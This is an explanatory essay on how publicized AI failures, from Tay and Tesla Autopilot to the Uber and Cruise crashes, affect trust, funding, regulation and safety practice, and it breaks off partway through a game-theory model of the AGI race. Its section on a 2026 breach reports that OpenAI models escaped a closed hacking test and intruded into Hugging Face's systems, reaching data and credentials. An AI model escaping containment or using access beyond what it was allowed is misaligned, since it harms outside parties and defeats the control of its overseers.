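# How high-profile deployment failures reshape funding, trust and regulation for AI

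## What counts as a high-profile AI failure and which cases the debate rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems drive cars, talk with the public and carry out long tasks on computer networks, and they sometimes fail publicly. A failure may kill someone or only embarrass the company that built the system. In either case, people argue about whether it will make the public stop trusting the technology, investors pull out, lawmakers act or companies take more care. The answer matters to anyone planning for safer AI, because their plans will depend on whether they expect accidents to lead to good rules or to secrecy.

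A *deployment failure* is a publicly known harm, breach or embarrassment that an AI system causes in real use or in a test that reaches the outside world. This excludes mishaps that a company catches and keeps to itself, and outsiders can't tell how many there are. Tests count because two of the most discussed failures involved systems still under trial. A *shock* is a deployment failure prominent enough to draw national attention from the press, investors or officials.

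### Injuries, bad outputs and unmet promises

Physical harm is the most obvious kind of failure, and most of the well-documented examples are road crashes. In other cases the harm comes from an output, meaning something the system writes, shows or does on a computer. Examples include a chatbot's racist message and an Australian case, listed in the AI Incident Database, in which an AI note-taking tool reportedly added a false claim of drug use to a patient's medical record. An AI agent that breaks into another company's servers also fits this category better than physical harm.

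An *unmet promise* is a technology's failure to do what its backers said it would, without an accident or injury. It stretches the definition above, since there may be no single day on which anything went wrong. It still belongs in the discussion because the people who react to a crash also react to a disappointment. Funding for AI research fell sharply in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, during the so-called AI winters, and no accident set off either decline.

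Unmet promises can also be hard to separate from injuries. Tesla advertised a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) objected that cars with the advertised features could not drive themselves then and still cannot. In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, found a gap between what drivers expected of Tesla's software and what it could do, and concluded that this gap had led to avoidable crashes.

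### Who is driving

Three of the five main cases involve cars, and who answers for a crash depends on what sort of car it was.

*Driver assistance* software, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and brakes while a human must stay ready to take over. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends rules but cannot impose them, distinguishes driver assistance from automated driving in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). With driver assistance, the human is always responsible for operating the car and spotting hazards. An automated driving system performs the whole driving task, including avoiding hazards, within set limits such as a mapped area or good weather. On the six-level scale from SAE International, a standards body, driver assistance covers Levels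 0 to 2 and automated driving covers Levels 3 to 5.

A *robotaxi* is a taxi that operates without a human driver on board. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, describes its system as Level 4, according to the NTSB's account of a 2026 crash that left a student with minor injuries. A test car with a safety driver falls between a robotaxi and a car driven by a person. Its developers intend the software to drive alone one day but do not yet trust it to, so they pay someone to watch the road and intervene.

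When a car with driver assistance crashes, people first suspect the customer who was driving, and the manufacturer has to answer only for a design that let the customer's attention drift. In a test car, the person monitoring the system works for the developer, which chose, trained and supervised them. In a robotaxi, there is no one on board to blame. American regulation fits these arrangements badly because federal agencies set standards for vehicles while states have traditionally regulated drivers, and self-driving software is partly vehicle and partly driver. Uber, for example, had switched off the factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking in its Volvo test cars, but the cars still met every applicable federal standard because none required those features.

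Unlike robotaxis, driver assistance systems and test cars depend on a person to watch for rare faults. People are very poor at this, and the NTSB points to research showing that they get worse at it as the machine gets better, an effect psychologists call automation complacency. NHTSA's review of Tesla's Autopilot fits this pattern. In 211 of the 467 crashes it analyzed in detail, the car hit something ahead that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard. At the end of March 2026, the NTSB also concluded that drivers' overreliance on Ford's hands-free system had contributed to two fatal crashes, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026).

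### The five cases

| Case | Who ran the system | Stage | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 2016 | Microsoft | Public experiment | Offensive posts |
| Tesla Autopilot, from 2016 | Tesla's customers, as drivers | On sale | Deaths and injuries |
| Uber test car, March 2018 | Uber, with a safety driver | Road test | One death |
| Cruise robotaxi, October 2023 | Cruise, with no driver | Taxi service | One serious injury |
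| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | OpenAI | Internal test | Intrusion into another company's systems |

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit released Tay, an experimental chatbot, on March 23, 2016. Within 24 hours, Tay was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages on Twitter. By March 25, Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, had apologized for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

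**Tesla Autopilot.** On May 7, 2016, a Tesla driver using Autopilot died near Williston, Florida, when the car ran under a truck trailer that was turning across the road. It was the first known US death in a car using Autopilot. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention, which it found Autopilot's design had permitted. NHTSA's own investigation, closed in April 2024, identified at least 13 fatal crashes, with 14 deaths, in which foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part.

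Those figures are minimums. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 and set aside about half of them, some because Autopilot was off or another driver was at fault, and others because there was too little data to judge. Tesla discontinued Autopilot in the United States and Canada, the system's largest market, in January 2026, according to Electrek (2026), a news site covering electric vehicles.

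**The Uber test car.** On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car under software control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez (named in WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*), had been looking down toward a cell phone until about a second before the collision. The National Transportation Safety Board named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing cause.

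**The Cruise robotaxi.** On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its detection system did not register a person underneath, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. She survived. Cruise later admitted, in a settlement with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, that its written report to NHTSA had left out the dragging.

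The Cruise case involved two failures, the crash itself and the company's handling of its briefings with officials. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm whose investigation Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew the car had dragged a pedestrian by the time the company met officials the next day. Staff planned to play a video and let it "speak for itself", but internet problems disrupted the video in three of the meetings. The later consequences for Cruise therefore cannot be attributed to the crash alone.

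On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agent was its own. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of several models, including one not yet released, when they escaped the closed test environment (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The agent reached some internal datasets and login credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

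The known damage from the Hugging Face breach was modest, and the alarm came from what it might foreshadow. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, called it "possibly the first of its kind" in a statement reported in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it marked an important moment for AI safety. The attention a failure gets does not match the injury it causes. Tay became notorious in two days without physically hurting anyone, while the Autopilot deaths accumulated over years.

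### What gets into the record

An *incident database* is a public catalogue of AI failures, mostly compiled from news reports. Entry numbers in one of the largest, the AI Incident Database, had reached 1,697 by September 2026. Its founders borrowed the idea from aviation, where specialist investigators publish what went wrong so the whole industry can fix it. Most AI failures have no such investigators, so the database's editors rely on journalists' accounts.

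In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database and warned that they are not a representative sample of AI harms. Journalists prefer surprising and controversial stories, nearly all the reports are in English, and a handful of contributors have submitted hundreds of reports while most have submitted one. The number of articles filed under an incident is also a poor guide to how much attention it attracted. One prolific contributor told the researchers that the search for more articles ended when they added nothing new or when time ran out.

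Tesla crashes give a sense of how many incidents the databases miss. Richards and colleagues found 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes in the largest group they examined, which covered cases where big technology companies harmed users of their own systems. A 2021 federal order requires manufacturers to report certain crashes that happen with driver assistance engaged or recently switched off, and by Electrek's count Tesla has reported nearly 4,000. Most of those never made national news, and many perhaps did not deserve to. Still, a rise in database entries could mean more failures or more reporters looking for them, and the entries alone are not enough to tell which.

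Official counts are also incomplete. In a letter on Tesla's data, Senator Markey's office points out that the company may receive no data from a crash violent enough to destroy the car's communications equipment, so some of the worst crashes could be missing from the counts.

The same filter helps explain why cars dominate the debate. Federal investigators publish long technical reports on major crashes, and nothing comparable exists for most other AI failures. The filter also means that all five cases are famous. They can show what followed a shock, but they are much weaker evidence of what would have happened without one. Judging that would require comparing them with less publicized failures.

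### Four things a shock can move

People who say that an accident "set AI back" or "made AI safer" may be referring to its effect on trust, money, rules or safety practice. Trust is the public's willingness to use an AI system or share a road with one. Money includes share prices, new investment and what a parent company will go on spending. Rules are binding requirements, such as laws and permit conditions, as opposed to voluntary guidance. A *safety practice* is a lasting routine that lowers risk, such as testing before release, monitoring, incident reporting or independent audit. A company that halts its tests for a few months and then resumes them unchanged has not adopted a safety practice.

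These effects do not always occur together. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that raise an alert when the driver looks away. Federal guidance on automated vehicles, however, was still voluntary a year later, when the NTSB complained about it. General Motors cut costs at Cruise by laying off nearly a quarter of the workforce, but the company also appointed a new chief safety officer (Mathews, 2024, *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup*).

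There are roughly three views on the effects of high-profile AI failures. Some people think visible failures speed up progress on safety, because a real accident moves the public, officials and engineers to act when forecasts of one did not. Others think failures slow it down, because companies learn to hide what went wrong and a frightened public may reject technology that could have saved lives. A third view is that most failures are forgotten once the news coverage ends, and that they have lasting effects only where institutions were ready to make use of them.

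## The case that failures speed up safety

People who expect visible failures to make AI safer usually argue from history. Many of the rules that now govern cars, aircraft, chemical plants and oil rigs came after people had died. Officials who act on a forecast of harm have to spend money and anger an industry over something that may never happen. Once the harm has occurred, officials have evidence that the danger is real, a public that is paying attention, and someone to blame.

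Some people who work on AI compliance already plan on this basis. In June 2026 the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, held a conference session on which AI disaster might set off the next wave of regulation, with a lawyer from Anthropic on the panel. The session description, IAPP's *Predicting the Next AI Disaster* (2026), compares today's light regulation of AI with that of finance before the banking crash of 2007–08 and privacy before Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance. The crash led to sweeping financial reforms, and the disclosures sped up the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR.

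### From event to law

Political scientists have a standard account of how this happens, which John Kingdon set out in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policy* after interviewing people who worked on American health and transportation policy. He described three "streams" that run mostly independently: the problems competing for officials' attention, the proposals that specialists have ready, and the politics of the moment, including who holds office and what officials think the public wants. When a problem meets an available proposal in a favorable political climate, a *policy window* opens, a short period in which a change has a real chance of being adopted.

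Kingdon thought statistics were often not enough to get a problem noticed. Problems "need a little push", he wrote, which a crisis or disaster can supply. He called this push a focusing event, but he also used the term for symbols that catch on and for policymakers' personal experiences, which made the idea hard to test.

Thomas Birkland narrowed the term "focusing event" in his 1997 book *After Disaster*. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reproduces his definition. A potential focusing event is "sudden, relatively rare", and either harmful or a sign of possible future harm. The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community of interest. The event is also "known to policy makers and the public virtually simultaneously", so the industry involved has little time to manage the news. Birkland said "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention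 an event will attract.

In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) describes how groups that want change present the event as proof that existing policy has failed. They argue that their own proposal, often written years earlier, would have prevented or reduced the harm. Officials feel pressure to act while the public is still alarmed. Opponents try to delay, because the drawbacks of reform become clearer as the alarm fades.

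The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 fits this argument best. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spill legislation for fourteen years when the tanker ran aground in Alaska, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. According to DeLeo and colleagues, the act substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to spills. Birkland found that after the spill, environmental groups testified before congressional committees more often and were more likely to name particular spills. Oil industry representatives testified less often, and when they did, they talked about spills in general and avoided linking the problem to the Exxon Valdez. Television pictures of oil-covered animals in a wilderness had made the event very hard to defend.

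The 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results than the Exxon Valdez oil spill. It did no visible damage and, by all accounts, killed no one. The nuclear industry was therefore much more willing to discuss the accident before Congress than the oil industry was to discuss the spill, and it argued that the plant's backup systems had worked. Politicians were already divided over nuclear power, and the government had begun to shift from promoting it to regulating it about five years earlier. Among the AI cases, the Hugging Face breach looks more like Three Mile Island than the Exxon Valdez, because most of the alarm was about harm that had not happened.

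Kingdon also noticed that harm concentrated in one place and time attracts more attention than the same harm spread out. Aviation is more prone to focusing events than driving, even though flying is safer, because a plane crash kills many people at once rather than a few at a time. The same reasoning suggests that the Autopilot deaths, scattered over years and many roads, put less pressure on officials than the same number of deaths in a single event would have.

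### Accidents as a source of information

For Birkland and Kingdon, accidents matter mainly because they draw attention. In *Risky Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Giampiero Lupo, a researcher at Italy's National Research Council, puts more weight on the information accidents provide. He calls the history of high-tech regulation "a path studded with incidents". New technologies are often too complex for anyone to find all their weak points in advance, and companies protect the details as trade secrets, so outsiders sometimes learn how a system works only after it has hurt someone.

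Several of Lupo's examples are single disasters. In 1988, an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. Britain then moved responsibility for offshore safety from its Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive, so that one department would no longer oversee both safety and oil production. It also required a "safety case" for every offshore installation, based on an analysis of its risks. In 1976, an accident at a chemical plant near Seveso in northern Italy exposed residents to dioxin. It was a decisive factor behind a European directive on sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances.

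Other rules came from studying several accidents together. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, introduced English-language standards for pilots and air traffic controllers after an analysis of seven accidents between 1976 and 2001 that killed 1,460 people.

Lupo's account of cars fits the theory less well. Until the 1960s, American road safety policy tried to prevent collisions through better roads, better brakes, driver education and traffic law. By 1966 about 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads. Policy then shifted toward "crashworthiness", the idea that some crashes will always happen, so manufacturers must build cars that protect the people inside. This moved much of the responsibility from drivers to carmakers, which is also what critics of Autopilot want. But Lupo attributes the change to the annual death toll and names no particular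 crash that caused it. His account therefore supports the claim that rules follow harm more strongly than the claim that they follow shocks.

Few AI guidelines include plans for learning from accidents. Of the 108 AI ethics documents Lupo examined, three mentioned investigating incidents, and none specified who should collect and analyze the data. He considered the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act groundbreaking because it would require companies to report serious incidents to national authorities, which would then investigate.

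### The aviation model

Supporters of this view often point to commercial aviation, where learning from accidents is routine. Crash investigators work for neither the airline nor the manufacturer, and their published reports let regulators and companies, including those not involved in the crash, correct designs, training and rules.

Aviation databases also include near misses. A small cockpit fire that the crew puts out is an "incident", or an "accident" if it burns someone. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration and NASA maintain such records, according to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025).

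Investigators also try to look beyond the last person who made a mistake. Lupo describes the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which each layer of protection has holes and a disaster happens when the holes in all the layers line up. For example, a pilot may take off without clearance because he is exhausted, the airline paired him with the wrong colleague and the control tower is short of staff. The NTSB reasoned similarly about the Uber crash when it listed the company's weak safety culture alongside the safety driver's distraction.

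Sean McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database, wanted AI developers to have a similar record of past failures. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) gives the example of a social network preparing to launch automatic translation. Its risk officer could search the database and find a case in which software translated "good morning" as "attack them" and police arrested the user who had posted it. The company might then decide to label machine translations clearly.

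McGregor attributes part of aviation's 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970 to the industry's shared records. He does not say how large a part, and better equipment and training would have saved lives anyway. Incentives matter too. Lupo points out that airlines lose money when flying seems unsafe, whereas insurance protects shipping companies from much of the cost of a disaster at sea.

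The AI databases have only part of this system. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) notes that no law requires companies to report failures to the databases or provides for checking the reports.

### What rocket launches show about learning

The argument also depends on individual organizations learning from their failures. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai tried to measure whether they do, using space launches, where failures are costly and hard to hide. Their data covered 4,663 launch attempts by 36 organizations in nine countries, from Sputnik 1 in October 1957 to March 2004, according to Winnipeg Agilist's *celebrate failure part 1* (2012), a blog post that quotes the study at length. A little over 9 percent of the launches failed.

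The researchers estimated how an organization's earlier successes and failures affected the chance that a launch would fail, allowing for knowledge to fade over time. Past failures made another failure less likely, while past successes had no detectable effect. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* reports that after a year, organizations retained 89 percent of what they had learned from a failure, compared with 34 percent for a success. Organizations also learned from others' failures, and more from large failures than from small ones. The improvement was relative to an organization's own record, so one that has just failed is not necessarily safer than one that has just succeeded.

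Two space shuttle flights illustrate the result. In 2002 a piece of foam insulation came off the shuttle Atlantis during launch. The mission succeeded, and NASA investigated only minimally. A few months later the same fault destroyed the shuttle Columbia and killed its crew of seven. This time investigators went through 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

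The shuttle's longer history is less encouraging, because NASA had already lost Challenger and its crew in 1986. Madsen and Desai cite the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who concluded that an ingrained habit of ignoring failures was the most important organizational cause of both the Challenger and Columbia disasters. If she was right, whatever NASA learned from Challenger had not lasted.

There is also a statistical objection. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, examined the kind of model that Madsen and Desai and several other researchers had used. In its simplest form, it is:

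chance of failure = a + b × (past successes) + c × (past failures)

If c is negative, past failures seem to reduce the risk. Victor Bennett and Jason Snyder generated 1,000 imaginary attempts, each with the same 1 percent chance of failing, so that no learning was possible. The model still indicated that each past failure cut the risk by about 3 percentage points. Over 1,000 repetitions of the exercise, the model correctly showed no effect less than 1 percent of the time.

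Every attempt between the second failure and the third is, by definition, a success. Within any stretch like this, the failure comes when the count of successes is at its highest, so b is positive and past successes appear to raise the risk of failure. But the true failure rate is constant, so c has to be negative to offset that apparent rise, which makes past failures appear to reduce the risk.

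Bennett and Snyder then tried a method without this flaw on more than 111,000 American liver transplants and found no direct evidence of learning. If a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same hospital was, if anything, slightly more likely to die. They did not reanalyze the rocket data, and they accept that the extra controls in earlier studies may have reduced the problem. Even so, Madsen and Desai's figures, including the contrast between 89 and 34 percent, now look much less secure than they did in 2010.

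Even if the launch result is right, it may not apply to AI. Schulze, Barlow and Angus observe in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments* that the evidence for learning from failure comes from settings where failures are rare and their causes fairly clear. An AI developer may not understand how its own system reached a decision.

### Cases picked because reform followed

Exxon Valdez, Piper Alpha and Seveso appear in this argument because new rules followed them. A list chosen this way leaves out the disasters after which nothing changed, so it cannot be used to estimate how often harm leads to reform.

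Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, avoided this problem by studying 85 countries regardless of what they had done. They compared the floods, storms and other natural hazards each country suffered in 2007–2011 with later changes in its disaster policies, which governments scored from 1 to 5. Most countries reported progress, but those with more frequent or severe disasters did not report more of it. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative.

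Birkland has become more cautious. In 2019 he called his earlier theory "at best incomplete" and wrote that an event does not guarantee any change. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress quickly passed the USA Patriot Act, which contained many criminal justice measures that the political right had wanted for years. The commission that investigated the attacks was set up more than a year after they happened. During a policy window, legislators can therefore pass whatever proposal is ready before anyone has established what went wrong. A new law may also do little for safety. DeLeo and colleagues warn that many laws passed after disasters only add money to existing programs.

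Aviation has a different weakness as an example. Federal officials were investigating air crashes decades before the NTSB, which can subpoena evidence, was established in 1967. The 81-fold improvement McGregor cites starts in 1970, so an investigator with legal powers was in place throughout. The improvement is good evidence that such an investigator can turn accidents into safer aircraft, but we can infer little from it about what accidents achieve in an industry without one.

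Defenders of the view can reasonably answer some of these objections. A flood is a poor stand-in for an AI failure, because no company designed it and no engineer can correct it. The governments in the 85-country study also graded themselves. And defenders claim only that reform would come later, or not at all, without a disaster, not that every disaster produces reform. The Exxon Valdez case supports this better than most, because Congress had been deadlocked over oil spills for fourteen years without a comparable shock.

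Those who think failures speed up safety can also reply that disasters help put in place the arrangements for handling later accidents. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, took over offshore safety only after the Piper Alpha disaster.

A software failure may lead to change without a regulator. In September 2020 a Twitter user posted long images with Barack Obama's face at one end and Senator Mitch McConnell's at the other, to test which one the site's automatic cropping would show. It showed McConnell both times, and thousands of people saw or copied the test. Shaffer Shane (2023), in *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'*, recounts that Twitter soon abandoned the algorithm and said it had been wrong to use any algorithm for that task. The link between failure and response is unusually clear here, although photo cropping was a minor feature that Twitter could easily drop.

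None of this is a reason to wait for a disaster. In University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai advised studying small failures and near misses before a major failure occurs. But his research with Madsen found that organizations are poor at this.

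## The case that failures slow safety down

Desai's advice to study near misses depends on people inside a company recording and sharing them, and a public scandal may make them less willing to do that. People who expect failures to slow safety down also worry that a company's knowledge will be lost if it is driven out of business, that fear will hold back a technology that would have saved lives, and that a scare will make competitors race harder. Any one of these arguments could be right even if the others are wrong.

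### Why companies keep quiet

Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, describe why AI developers may conceal their failures. A developer that publishes its failures damages its own reputation, while everyone, including its competitors, can learn from them. If its competitors don't publish theirs, it will look worse than companies that had the same failures and said nothing. Developers that can't trust each other to publish therefore have a reason to stay quiet, even if all of them would be safer sharing. A high-profile failure makes silence more tempting, because companies see how angrily the public reacts.

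Some motorists already avoid reporting crashes, partly because they don't want to pay higher premiums. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, estimates in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Reporting is unpleasant for robotaxi companies too, but they are more likely to report every crash that qualifies because breaking the federal reporting rules could hurt their business.

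That comparison suggests the best reply to the argument, which is that regulators can punish concealment more heavily than the failure itself. Cruise withheld the dragging from officials and then lost its California permit. *The Cruise Shutdown Is Bad News for Tesla*, an article in the transportation newsletter Changing Lanes, argues that Cruise could have survived the crash but failed because it treated regulators as opponents. Other companies may have learned to be open with regulators, or they may have learned only that a single incident can badly damage a company.

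A reporting rule also covers only the data it lists. Robotaxi companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles. Without mileage, IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the other companies. Companies with good safety records have more reason to publish their mileage, but a company that doesn't publish it isn't necessarily hiding a bad record.

AI failures are probably easier to hide outside road traffic. A crash leaves a damaged car and often a witness, whereas an AI system may misbehave in a company's own test without anyone outside knowing. Avin and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to share incidents. Until they do, companies could report anonymously to a trusted third party. Anonymity would spare a company embarrassment, but customers would not know which company was at fault.

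### When a company leaves the field

A company that has just had a serious accident may understand the fault better than anyone else. If it closes, the people who studied the fault will disperse, and competitors may repeat the mistake. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, fourteen months after the San Francisco crash.

At least some of Cruise's knowledge survived. GM planned to move Cruise's technology and some of its staff into Super Cruise, GM's driver assistance system, though some of what Cruise had learned about running cars with no driver may have been of little use there. The technical fault also had a simple remedy, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes, which was to put a sensor under the car and program the software to keep the car still if someone is trapped. Changing Lanes guesses that every other company made these changes immediately, but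 says it has no inside information. Competitors might find it much harder to copy the remedy for a fault in the way a large AI model was trained.

A company's departure does more damage if the companies that remain are less careful. After Cruise closed, the leading American robotaxi companies were Waymo and Amazon's Zoox. Changing Lanes reports that Waymo had expanded gradually over nearly 15 years and cooperated with regulators, while Cruise had tried to grow quickly in dense cities. On this account, the less cautious company left. Crash records can't confirm this, because IIHS counted 50 crashes involving Cruise vehicles between 2021 and 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police, but had no mileage data to calculate a rate.

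AI developers use similar reasoning to explain why they should keep competing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), the finance researcher David Tan points out that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified building powerful AI by claiming to be safer than the alternatives. Since they cannot all be the most careful, outsiders need better evidence than a company's own claims before treating its departure as a loss for safety.

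### Lives lost to delay

Fear may also hold back a technology that is safer than what it would replace. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, so making all driving 10 percent safer would have saved about 3,700 lives that year. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless but accept the deaths that human drivers cause.

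In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a policy research organization, tried to estimate the harm of waiting for safer automated cars. They compared allowing the public to use the cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer.

Kalra and Groves used their model to examine 500 possible futures, two of which appear in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). The model projects road deaths from assumptions about how quickly people switch to automated cars, how safe those cars are at first and how fast they improve. It also allows for changes in how much people drive and in how safe ordinary cars are.

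In the first scenario, automated cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver. By 2035 they are about 90 percent safer. Most buyers are wary at first, so the cars take 40 years to account for 80 percent of all miles driven. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives.

In the second scenario, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, and the cars account for 80 percent of miles driven in 30 years. But by 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives, about 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario.

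The slightly safer cars of the 2020s account for little of this difference, because there are few of them and each prevents few deaths. Most of it comes later, because very safe cars become common sooner. The argument therefore depends on cars improving through experience on public roads, which they gain faster if more people use them.

Introducing self-driving cars early saved more lives in the long run in all 500 futures that Kalra and Groves modeled, and in the near term in most of them. At best, waiting led to a similar number of deaths, and only if the cars could improve quickly without wide deployment, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

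Waymo's record is a partial test of that judgment. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The reduction ranged from 65 percent in Los Angeles to 90 percent in San Francisco. Crashes involving serious injury or death were 95 percent less common, with about 3 compared to the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had.

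Those are the company's own calculations, but the independent IIHS study reached similar results for an earlier period. The study reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer of these per mile than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The overall crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 percent higher.

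Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period, while people drove about 222 billion in the same places. With that small share of the driving, it had reached something like RAND's stricter standard, at least for injuries. This weakens the claim that driverless cars must go into wide use while they are barely better than people. It also makes further delay harder to defend, since the cars may already be as safe as a cautious regulator would have wanted.

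That conclusion is less certain for deaths, which are what RAND counted. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to tell whether its cars cause fewer deaths. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) puts the distance needed for 99 percent confidence at 482 million kilometers (about 300 million miles) without a fatal crash. Waymo's total would fall short even if none of its crashes had been fatal. Waymo's published comparison also leaves out freeways and comes from cities with little snow.

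Crash rates also miss dangerous driving that does not end in a collision. In November 2026, federal regulators opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo's robotaxis had driven past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing, and the company had changed its software to prevent this. Its recall filing reported no collisions, but most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was fully in place (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*).

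Who is killed matters morally, as well as how many. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* raises the possibility that automated cars might protect their passengers but kill more cyclists, which the public might reject even if total deaths fell. So far, though, Waymo's rate of injury crashes with cyclists is 86 percent below the human rate, and its rate with pedestrians is 93 percent below.

The more serious objection is that launching early could provoke a backlash that cancels the gain. Kalra herself told RAND that a crash caused by even a fairly safe automated car could "grind the industry to a halt" and lead to the greatest loss of life of all. She thought the cars should probably be introduced when they were somewhere between slightly better than human drivers and nearly perfect. Groves similarly warned in Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected,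 Report Says* that the technology could be delayed if the public was not prepared for early deaths.

RAND's first scenario allows for wary buyers but not for a crash whose backlash stops sales altogether. A rough calculation from its figures suggests that launching early would still save more lives on average than waiting until 2040, unless the chance of such a backlash was above 47 percent. This assumes that the backlash would end the technology for good before it saved anyone, and that waiting would remove the risk. If the halt were only temporary, the chance would have to be higher. In futures where few lives would be lost by waiting, a much smaller risk would be enough to justify the delay. So far, neither the Uber death nor the Cruise crash has stopped Waymo from expanding.

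Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, when the report came out. RAND disclosed this and said neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

The argument from delay is strongest for technologies that replace something dangerous. It is much weaker for Tay or OpenAI's hacking tests, since pausing either would not obviously have caused any deaths.

### When a scare speeds up the race

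Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system that could do any intellectual task a person can. A *warning shot* is a limited AI failure taken as evidence of a much larger danger to come. Tan argues that, contrary to some people's hopes, a warning shot would not slow down the countries and companies trying to build AGI, and could even speed them up.

Tan's model has two competitors, such as the United States and China. The one that deploys AGI first is the leader and the other is the follower. There is a probability *p* that the system is safe, in which case the leader wins a prize worth *V*. If it is unsafe, a catastrophe costs each competitor *D*. The leader also pays a cost *I* to deploy the system. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

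leader = *p* × *V* − (1 − *p*) × *D* − *I*

follower = −(1 − *p*) × *D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. The gain from leading is *p* × *V* − *I*, however large *D* is.

The numbers below are invented and based on an 80 percent chance that the system is safe, a prize worth 100 and a deployment cost of 10.

| Cost of catastrophe | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Gain from leading |
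|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 − 10 − 10 = 60 | −10 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 80 − 200 − 10 = −130 | −200 | 70 |

When the damage from a catastrophe is 1,000, both competitors expect to lose, but each is still 70 better off as the leader than as the follower, so each tries to deploy first. Tan calls the range of such cases the "suicide region". This region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

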